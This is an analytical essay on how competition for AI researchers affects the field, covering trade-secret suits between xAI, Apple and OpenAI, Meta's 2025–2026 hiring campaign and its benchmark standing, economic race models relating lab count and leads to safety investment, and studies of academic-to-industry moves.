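Companies can sue when departing staff take confidential information, but the law gives them limited protection against what a former employee remembers. In a 1962 passage that Singh and Agrawal quote, the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote, "Mobility of personnel among firms provides a way of spreading information." Arrow argued that legal rights can only partly prevent this because a single item of information is so hard to define and tell apart from similar ones.

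Elon Musk's company xAI ran into this difficulty when it sued OpenAI for hiring its staff and allegedly encouraging them to steal secrets, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Lin wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. xAI amended its complaint and lost again on June 15. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that Lin found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to misuse its secrets.

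Lin also held that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, and did not let xAI amend its complaint again, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). In comments published by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, litigator Sarah Tishler explains that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets. A company may find evidence of this in copied files, but a conversation about failed experiments leaves much less evidence.

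Apple has made more progress in its own suit against OpenAI, which it filed on July 10, 2026. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple alleges that OpenAI used job interviews to extract confidential information about its hardware. Apple also claims that employees who had already moved to OpenAI told candidates what information to take and how to avoid security checks. In October, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over interview guides and scripts, according to Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026). Davila refused to give Apple early access to OpenAI's own hardware research but allowed Apple to make narrower requests.

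At a hearing on October 14, Davila said he was "highly likely" to issue an injunction against OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports that OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues, and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices for examination. OpenAI denies the allegations and says Apple is trying to stop staff from leaving.

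OpenAI filed counterclaims against Apple on November 27. It alleges that an employee who returned to Apple after six months had sent more than 100 confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts, according to *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026). It also objects to contract terms that bar former Apple staff from recruiting their old colleagues for a year. Apple denies obtaining OpenAI's secrets through the employee. AppleInsider's *Blatant theft of Apple's trade secrets by OpenAI detailed in latest suit* (2026) reports that Apple has since filed a more detailed account of OpenAI's alleged theft. Neither company has proved its claims, and the trial is due to begin on July 19, 2027. The dispute concerns consumer devices, whose designs and supplier lists can be copied as files, so a victory for Apple would not necessarily help an AI lab whose former researcher remembers which training methods failed.

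## What did Meta's hiring campaign achieve?

Meta's recruitment drive, which began in 2025, is the largest attempt so far to catch up with the leading labs by hiring their staff. In April 2025 Meta's models were far behind the leaders. By autumn 2026 they trailed by only a few points on a widely used index, though Meta never took first place. The recruits probably helped, but Meta also built huge data centres, reorganised its AI teams and adopted methods that competitors had published.

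### The campaign and its cost

The campaign followed the April 2025 release of Llama 4, which critics widely panned. Kahn (2026) writes in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta later admitted using special, unreleased versions of the model to raise its published benchmark scores.

In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Wang leads a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta signed four OpenAI researchers on a single Friday that month, including Jiahui Yu, who had led OpenAI's Perception team. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Meta soon had at least 16 scientists and engineers from other companies, including ten from OpenAI.

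Meta has kept recruiting since. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) lists among Meta's hires Jason Wei, Hyung Won Chung and Zhiqing Sun from OpenAI, and several founding staff of Thinking Machines Lab. In August 2026 Meta hired Luke Metz, who had rejoined OpenAI earlier that year after working at Thinking Machines (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

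Meta hasn't published the campaign's total cost. Kan and colleagues say it spent more than $1 billion to buy out the venture fund of two recruits, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. If it also gave 50 researchers $100 million each over four years, those packages would cost $5 billion, about a third of the price of the Scale AI stake. Meta still owns the stake, so the full $14.3 billion isn't a hiring cost. Even if all of it were counted, the total would be small next to the hundreds of billions of dollars that Kahn says Meta has committed to AI computing.

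### Meta's scores against the leaders

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis rates models on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gives the new model 52 points, which put it fourth, and Llama 4 Maverick 18. Meta has since released several more models:

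| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Leader at the time | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 57 |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 (limited preview) | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
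| November | Muse Wonder | 44 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |

The leaders' April scores come from *Life After Llama*, and the October scores from Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. The November scores come from two Artificial Analysis pages, one on Meta's low-cost Muse Ember model and one on Claude Fable 5.2.

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests. The April scores match version 4.0 of the index, which averages ten benchmarks, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Raschka's online gallery of models now uses version 5.0. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) listed the original Muse Spark at 43 instead of 52. Muse Spark 1.3's score fell further, from 62 at its release to 37 on Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* page after Muse Wonder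 came out.

The choice of tests also affects the gap between models. GPT-5.4 led Muse Spark by five points in April but by eight on the July version.

The summer scores can be compared more fairly because Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gives scores for several earlier models on the same version of the index. Meta's newest model was nine points behind the leading model at the time in July, six behind in August and four behind in September. The September figure is for a version of the model that only Meta's partners could use, and the generally available version was five points behind.

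The 21-point gap in November is not directly comparable with the earlier results. It comes from a different index, and it uses the score for Muse Wonder, which had been four points below Muse Wonder Full in October. Anthropic had also released a stronger model. Meta's position had probably worsened, though by less than the table shows.

Other testers were less impressed by Muse Spark, Meta's first model after the hiring campaign. Kan and colleagues thought it was arguably a step backwards relative to the competition. Llama 3 had been the best open-weight model at its release, while Muse Spark trailed two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. Kan and colleagues still expected Meta to improve quickly and thought it might catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, though not before the end of 2026.

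### How much credit the recruits deserve

The jump from 18 to 52 points overstates what the recruits contributed. Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, whereas Llama 4 answered without first working through the problem. DeepSeek and Moonshot had published their methods for building reasoning models three months before Llama 4 came out, so Meta could have built one without hiring anyone from OpenAI.

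Meta's main claim about its new methods, as Kahn reports it, is that it can now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Anson Ho's estimates suggest that methods across the field improve six- to tenfold a year. A gain of a little over tenfold between April 2025 and April 2026 is therefore roughly what a lab would achieve by keeping up with the field.

More computing power probably helped the later models. Kan and colleagues describe five Meta data-centre projects of at least one gigawatt each. They project that Meta will have more AI computing power than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, although Meta uses some of it for advertising and recommendations. Meta trained Muse Wonder at one of these sites, Prometheus in Ohio.

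In May 2026 Meta also reassigned about 3,000 of its existing engineers to write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, along with the software that checks a model's answers. For comparison, experts working for Mercor, a large supplier of such data, logged about 2.5 million hours in the second quarter, equivalent to about 4,800 full-time workers. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reports that Meta's rating on a test of office tasks then rose from 1,371 in July to 1,631 in August. The timing is consistent with the new tasks having helped, but Meta hasn't shown how much of the gain came from them.

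Chinese companies reached similar scores without a comparable campaign, so pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars were evidently not necessary to achieve them. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tied with Muse Spark 1.1 in July, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Muse Spark 1.2 by 57 points to 54 in August.

The best argument for hiring the recruits is Meta's record before they arrived. In early 2025 the company already had plenty of money and computing power, and it could read the same papers as everyone else, yet Llama 4 was disappointing. Meta's staff or management had to change. The company changed both at once, so nobody outside it can separate their effects.

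The recruits probably helped Meta mainly by saving time. Those from OpenAI presumably knew which designs had failed there, and Meta rebuilt its training methods in about nine months. Without the recruits, this might have taken several months longer. They are unlikely to have saved years, because Z.ai and Moonshot reached the same level at about the same time.

### Arrivals and departures

Meta had trouble keeping staff before the campaign began. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that Meta had kept 64% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI, 78% at DeepMind and 80% at Anthropic (Fortune, 2025).

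Some recruits left almost immediately. *Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* reports that the machine-learning scientist Ethan Knight left within weeks, and that Avi Verma, formerly of OpenAI, completed the joining formalities but never started work. Andrew Tulloch, one of the best-paid recruits, stayed longer. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported his departure on September 9, 2026, the day after Meta launched its Muse assistant. He had delayed leaving until the launch.

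The broadest figures come from People in AI, a company that analyses LinkedIn profiles. It found that Meta hired 778 research scientists in the year to August 2026 and lost 785, according to Huxiu's *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (2026). The departures amount to an annual loss of about 19%, the highest of the four frontier labs compared. Huxiu cautions that the data are self-reported and support only rough comparisons between companies.

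These figures are hard to compare with Zeki Data's count of three arrivals at Meta for each departure, because Zeki's ratio covers 2025 and includes many kinds of engineer, while People in AI counted only research scientists over a period that included large layoffs in 2026. Neither figure is good evidence about the star recruits. A loss of 785 people at a rate of 19% implies a pool of about 4,100, so even 50 highly paid recruits would be little more than 1% of it.

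Much of the later turnover seems to have resulted from how Meta treated its other staff. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, reports that Meta laid off 10% of its employees while making record profits, and reassigned 20–30% of its software engineers to data work with almost no notice. Many began looking for other jobs. Kan and colleagues consider the data work intellectually demanding, but Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, reports that some staff found it mind-numbing.

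Meta then began to offer shares worth between $400,000 and more than $1 million to persuade senior engineers who had resigned to stay. Gergely confirmed three cases in which an engineer with an offer from Anthropic received a counter-offer of more than $1 million. Two turned it down, and the third accepted it but left for Anthropic a month later. Gergely's sources are mostly engineers who were leaving or thinking about it, so they may give too bleak a picture. Still, the cases suggest that Meta lost experienced people partly because of the reorganisation that improved its models.

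### Whether the other labs slowed down

OpenAI lost the most people in the first wave, but its models stayed near the top. It had the highest-scoring model when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of its index, shared first place in April 2026, and ranked second in November. The ten researchers OpenAI lost were about 2% of the 500 people in its research lab in 2025, although they included Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT.

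Smaller companies had more to lose from Meta's hiring. Meta hired five founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, according to NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab*. The start-up still more than quadrupled its staff to about 130, partly by hiring from Meta. Soumith Chintala, a former Meta employee, became the start-up's chief technology officer. The company was still releasing models in November 2026.

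Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers also left the teams behind SpaceXAI's Grok models after SpaceX bought the company in February. Meta hired some of them. In September, Grok 4.6 still tied with the generally available version of Muse Spark 1.3.

None of these labs visibly slowed down, but benchmarks can't show what they would have achieved if nobody had left. OpenAI might have kept first place with the researchers it lost. Its rapid hiring may also have hidden the effects of those departures.

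The campaign gave the field another company close to the frontier, but it hasn't clearly advanced the frontier itself, since Meta has never had the top model on the index. Meta did offer similar performance for less money. Artificial Analysis estimated that the generally available Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per test task, compared with $0.95 for an OpenAI model with the same score.

### Meta's turn to closed models

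The campaign coincided with a clearer change in direction. Meta had released its Llama models with open weights, so anyone could download them and run them on their own computers. Muse Spark was its first frontier model without open weights. *Life After Llama* notes that Meta also kept the model's size, design and training data secret. Many developers who had built products on Llama were worried.

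The New York Times reported in July 2025, weeks after the new division started, that the division's executives had already discussed a closed model. Many of the recruits came from OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed. High pay also means Meta gives up more by publishing its models. If it pays $100 million for a researcher's knowledge and then publishes a model built on that knowledge, competitors can study the model for free.

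But the timing alone can't show that hiring led Meta to close its models, because Meta had other reasons to close them. It began selling access to them, and free copies would have competed with that business. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) links the change to Meta's falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

Meta has since partly returned to open weights. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from a much larger one, which runs on a personal computer. Mark Zuckerberg promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "soon". In mid-October, Artificial Analysis still called an Nvidia model with 26 points the leading American open-weight model. Muse Spark 1.2 would almost certainly have scored higher, so Meta had apparently not yet released its weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) says Muse Wonder is available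 through the company's own services and does not mention downloadable weights.

Meta's researchers also have a different goal from many of their former colleagues. Wang told Bloomberg that other companies had concentrated on coding agents while Meta wanted to build personal ones (Griffin, 2026, *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*). Meta also enlisted more than 1,000 doctors to help prepare training data for health questions. The researchers it hired from OpenAI have therefore probably put some of their effort into consumer assistants instead of coding.

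Developers who wanted a strong open-weight model could still use Moonshot's Kimi K3, so Meta's retreat didn't end open development near the frontier. It did leave Chinese companies with a larger share of that development.

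## Does competition for staff make companies race harder?

By September 2026 Meta was within a few points of the leading labs, so they had another close competitor. Even labs that lost nobody to Meta may have sped up, or cut back on safety work, to stay ahead of it. One company's hiring can therefore change the pace and direction of the field through its competitors' decisions as well as its recruits' work.

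### A lead makes caution affordable

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model, counts talent and money as part of capability, so hiring can raise a team's capability.

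A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a competitor's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps it in front, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

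For example, suppose enmity is 1, the leader's capability is 1.0 and the runner-up's is 0.4. The lead is 0.6, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. The runner-up then poaches researchers from the leader, which moves 0.15 of capability from one to the other. The lead shrinks to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If the runner-up had gained the same capability by hiring from universities, the lead would have shrunk only to 0.45. If the leader had poached from the runner-up instead, its lead and its safety level would both have risen to 0.9.

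Lower enmity can make up for a smaller lead. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.3 is enough for a safety level of 0.6. Disputes over poaching, such as xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI, presumably raise enmity.

The model also gives the average chance of disaster across all possible capabilities. With enmity at 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give these results:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
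|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

With five teams, the top two are likely to be closer in capability than if there were only two, so the leader has less room for caution. Teams also have more reason to take risks when they know that they are weak or that a competitor is close behind. Recruits know roughly how far their former employer has got, so poaching may increase the danger by giving teams this knowledge. However, adding teams makes a disaster slightly less likely if capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability.

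The model has one finish line, and each team makes one decision. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two companies change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced company's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

When that risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. The trailing company races to catch up, while the leader stops at some point and waits for its competitor or for safety research. Once the companies are level, both pause, unless they are already too far ahead of safety research. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium.

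A hire that helps the follower catch up could therefore lead to a pause, whereas Armstrong and colleagues would expect more risk-taking. The two models also differ on the effect of information. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because one can build up a lead before the other responds. Recruits who reveal what a competitor has developed would make such cheating harder. Labs do watch and respond to each other, as in this model, but there are more than two of them, and an agreement to hold back is presumably harder to keep among more companies.

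### How close competitors behave

The race models assume that companies respond to a close competitor. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) explains why this should depend on how far apart the companies are. Suppose a market leader earns $100 million and a company that is behind earns nothing. If two companies are level and compete gently, each might earn $40 million, so pulling ahead is worth another $60 million. If they compete fiercely and earn only $10 million each, pulling ahead is worth $90 million. But fierce competition also cuts the reward for catching up from $40 million to $10 million, so a company that is behind has less reason to try.

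Aghion and colleagues tested how competition affects patenting, using data on 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They weighted patents by how often later patents cited them, and used low profit margins as a sign of strong competition. Patenting rose with competition up to about the level of the median industry, then fell. The curve looked similar when they used privatisations, competition inquiries and the European single market to isolate the effect of competition. Industries whose companies had similar levels of technology also patented more at any level of competition.

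If AI works the same way, hiring that makes labs more evenly matched should make all of them innovate faster. However, the study measured competition for customers, which doesn't always grow with competition for staff, and frontier labs rarely patent their best methods.

A company that is far behind may give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* argues that a follower should drop out if the leader can be sure of staying ahead, but compete hard if it has a chance to overtake. Hiring a researcher with a better method could give a follower that chance.

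Makers of hard disk drives, who competed for decades to fit more data onto each disk, behaved much like this. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that companies behind the leader innovated more than the leader did, though the effect was weaker when there were many new entrants. According to *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (Franco and Filson, 2000), companies just behind the leaders tended to catch up, while those further behind were more likely to leave the industry.

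Established companies had a reason to hold back, because a new type of drive would take sales from their existing ones. Igami estimates that this explains at least 51% of their delay in adopting new technology, compared with new entrants, from 1981 to 1998. The risk of losing existing sales seems to matter less in AI. Anthropic kept replacing its own top-ranked model in the second half of 2026, which a leader trying to protect its existing products would be unlikely to do.

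Some experimental evidence also suggests that falling behind makes people less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants for a race of at least five rounds. Each round, a player chose either "safe" development, which moved them forward one step, or "unsafe" development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

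Players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The finding about falling behind is tentative. The researchers looked for it only after the data failed to support their original hypotheses, and it was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. The players were not running companies, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk.

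The clearest example of an AI lab reacting to a competitor came in December 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "code red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. He moved resources from planned products to respond faster. Google's rehiring of Noam Shazeer the year before may have helped prompt this, but Google also had enormous computing power and thousands of other staff, so it might have overtaken ChatGPT without him.

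### Former colleagues as new competitors

Researchers who leave can also start a competitor. Franco and Filson identified 40 cases between 1977 and 1997 in which staff left a disk drive manufacturer to start another. These new companies did much better than other entrants. An earlier study they cite found that 16 of 40 companies founded by former industry employees survived until 1989, compared with 3 of 28 others.

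The companies with the best technology were the most likely to lose staff in this way. If a company's drives went from holding a quarter as much data per square inch as the best available to holding three quarters as much, its chance of producing a new competitor in a given year would rise from 11% to 18%. Company size made no significant difference.

Anthropic is the main example in AI. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees, including Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Claude came out in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT.

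The founders might have achieved as much at OpenAI, so the field didn't necessarily gain from their work. Their departure did, however, give OpenAI a strong new competitor that could raise billions of dollars for chips and staff. It shows that experienced researchers can create a new lab, but not that bidding for staff encourages them to, since no competitor had hired the founders away. Very high pay may even discourage researchers from leaving, because someone with $100 million in unvested shares has a strong reason to stay.

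Economic models suggest that an extra lab makes the race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. The more companies share the pool, the larger the proportion that goes to speed. The supply of experienced researchers is also nearly fixed in the short run. For example, if three labs with 1,000 researchers between them assigned 20% to safety, and six labs sharing the same 1,000 assigned only 10%, the six labs would do half as much safety work.

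In this model, giving each company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner. When there are only a few companies, the extra resources also make the AI safer, but when there are many, they make a catastrophe more likely. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains why companies may race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. A catastrophe caused by a competitor would harm them anyway, so they may as well try to win.

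Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts illustrative numbers on the effect of adding labs. In Gan's model a lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers the industry's total hazard, a measure of accumulated catastrophe risk, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. A lab bears only part of the danger it creates, and each additional competitor gives it another rival to take the prize from. Both effects raise the threshold:

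| Labs | Required fall in hazard | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model also assumes that each new lab brings its own computing power, which fits a rich company such as Meta better than a start-up that hires staff from existing labs.

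A cautious new lab might instead slow its competitors down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's three-lab example, though, a small slowdown by one lab doesn't change the others' pace.

### Payrolls and release dates

High pay could also push labs to release products sooner, because they need revenue or new investment to cover it. There is little direct evidence for this, and the public accounts suggest that spending on computing power creates far more of the pressure. In the third quarter of 2026, staff made up about 15% of Anthropic's combined spending on staff and computing, so halving the payroll would have cut that total by only about 7%.

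Pay in shares puts even less immediate pressure on a lab's cash. OpenAI's stock-based pay in the first quarter of 2026 equaled about 40% of its revenue, but OpenAI didn't have to pay this in cash. Shares may create pressure later, since employees who can't sell them have a reason to want a stock-market listing, and investors will look for rapid growth before they buy.

Start-ups with little revenue are more exposed to high salary costs. The $1.1 billion that Ineffable Intelligence raised would pay 20 researchers $30 million a year each for less than two years, even if the company spent nothing on chips. A company in that position would have to pay mostly in shares, find more investors or sell something soon.

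Labs may also hurry for reasons that have little to do with pay. OpenAI's "code red", for example, was a response to a competitor's model. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies may release AI too early when the first to market has an advantage, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. Researchers who carry methods between labs make the technologies more similar, so poaching could bring releases forward even if pay didn't rise. But in the paper's theoretical model, a company may also prefer to wait and learn from a competitor's release.

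### When bidding thins out the field

Competition for staff could also slow the race by spreading experienced people too thinly. Suppose a large training run needs ten experienced leaders and only 30 exist. Three labs with ten leaders each could all carry one out, but if the same people were split evenly among six labs, none could. But real teams are more flexible than this, and none of the labs that lost researchers to Meta visibly slowed down.

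Higher pay also raises the cost of staying in the race. Suppose labs have $12 billion a year between them, split equally, to cover their fixed costs. Six labs can survive if each needs $2 billion, but only four can if bidding for staff raises that to $3 billion.

Three start-ups that had trained their own large models ceased to be contenders at the frontier after losing their leading people. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff, Amazon hired Adept's leaders, and Google made its deal with Character.AI. The start-ups may have struggled to afford enough computing power anyway. Meanwhile Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai have moved closer to the leaders, so the number of strong competitors hasn't clearly fallen.

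Having fewer companies would not necessarily make the race safer. When teams know each other's capabilities in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over the runner-up. Suppose three labs have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4, with enmity at 1. The leader's safety level is 0.1. Closing the weakest lab doesn't change that, but if its staff then join the runner-up and raise that lab's capability to 0.95, the leader's safety level falls to 0.05. Merging the top two labs instead would raise the safety level to at least 0.6, because the combined lab would lead the weakest by at least that much.

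The disk drive industry suggests how losing competitors might affect the pace of AI development. About a dozen global manufacturers merged into three over 20 years. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) found that innovation increased with the number of competitors only up to a point, then levelled off. If AI is similar, losing one of many labs would barely slow the field, but losing one of the last few could slow it considerably.

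## Does the competition narrow what is researched or widen it?

Labs racing towards the same goal tend to bid for the same specialists. Since about 2012, companies have mostly wanted people who work on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, and more recently people who build language models. This demand could draw researchers away from other work, but it has also made a few of them so sought after that investors will give them a billion dollars to try a different approach.

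### Professors who left for companies

Universities add variety to AI research because professors largely choose their own topics, and their students may go on to found companies. Gofman and Jin (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied what happened to students when AI professors left. They searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities and found 211 who joined or founded a company between 2004 and 2018. Annual departures rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018. Google and DeepMind together hired 22 of the professors, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. In 2018, those who left had received almost 19% of all citations to AI professors at their universities, up from about 5% in 2005 to 2011.

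For each of 84 universities, Gofman and Jin calculated the share of AI professors who left each year. They then counted the students who graduated over the next few years and later founded AI start-ups. Their estimates allow for lasting differences between universities and for changes that affected all of them.

When the departure rate of tenured professors was one standard deviation (2 percentage points) higher, about 5% fewer graduates became AI founders. When tenured departures were one standard deviation higher four to six years before graduation, graduates' AI start-ups raised 20% less early funding, or about $1.66 million less for the average start-up.

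Gofman and Jin think the students learned less about AI. Departures before students enrolled and departures of deep-learning professors had the largest effects. Other software start-ups by graduates of the same universities didn't suffer, so a local downturn is an unlikely cause. The universities also attracted as many winners of prestigious doctoral fellowships as before, which suggests that the best students hadn't gone elsewhere.

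The study counts companies, though, and doesn't measure how different they were. A 5% fall across all 504 student founders in the sample would mean about 25 fewer founders, while 62 of the departing professors founded AI start-ups themselves, so the total number of new companies may not have fallen.

Universities also lose less teaching when professors leave only partly, as 70 of the 211 did. Before ChatGPT's release, many company labs let professors keep a university post. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that professors disagree about whether this has become rarer.

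### What researchers do after they move

In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) studied 60,701 researchers, 4,751 of whom moved from a university to a company. They paired each researcher who moved with a similar one who stayed, and compared their citation rankings each year. Those who moved gained about 8 percentile points at first, then lost 0.7 points a year, so the advantage disappeared after about ten years.

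Citations measure influence on other researchers who publish, not whether anyone changed topic. A follow-up by Jurowetzki and co-authors, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), gives more direct evidence about the direction of research. It found that researchers' work tended to become less novel after they joined a company. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), the study covered 143,000 researchers up to 2021 and found that papers became less disruptive the longer their authors stayed in industry. A disruptive paper is one that later researchers cite in place of the older work it built on.

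*Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites a 2024 study that seems to contradict this, in which papers by company teams were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited. Both results can be right, because companies hire unusually good researchers. Someone whose papers were more original than 90% of others could move to a company, write papers more original than only 80%, and still raise the company's average.

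Studies based on papers also lose track of people who stop publishing. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by linking publications to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. Its figures show how far the field had moved into companies before ChatGPT appeared. Earnings are in 2015 dollars.

| Measure | Around 2001 | Around 2020 |
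|---|---|---|
| Share of AI researchers in industry | 48% | 68% |
| Industry's share of AI papers | 27% | 32% |
| Industry's share of AI patents | 86% | 95% |
| Pay of the top 1% in industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Pay of the top 1% in universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |

After a permanent move to industry, researchers published 65% fewer papers a year on average and obtained 530% more patents. The percentage increase in patents is so large because few of them had patented before, and their chance of obtaining a patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points. Their pay rose by 63% relative to that of similar academics who changed jobs within academia.

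These moves most clearly affect publication, which is part of the direction of research. Their effect on research topics is harder to judge, because if researchers publish only a third as much as before, their papers may be a poor guide to what they work on.

### The variety of published topics

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured variety directly. They used software to sort AI preprints, up to August 2020, into several hundred topics based on the words in their abstracts. One of their measures, the Rao-Stirling index, can be written as

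D = the sum, over every pair of topics, of p₁ × p₂ × d

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two topics' shares of the research, and d is the distance between them, which is greater when they rarely appear in the same paper. Diversity is high when researchers spread their work evenly over topics that have little in common.

A fall in the diversity index can mean that researchers are abandoning other topics, or only that a popular topic is growing faster than the rest. Suppose a field has 500 papers on language models and 500 on robotics, with a distance of 1 between the topics. Its diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.25. If language-model papers then increase to 4,500 and robotics papers stay at 500, diversity falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.09, even though no one has left robotics.

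Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research topics rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017, though in some versions of the analysis it later fell. The number of papers on less popular topics may well have kept rising, since 60% of the AI papers they studied appeared after 2018.

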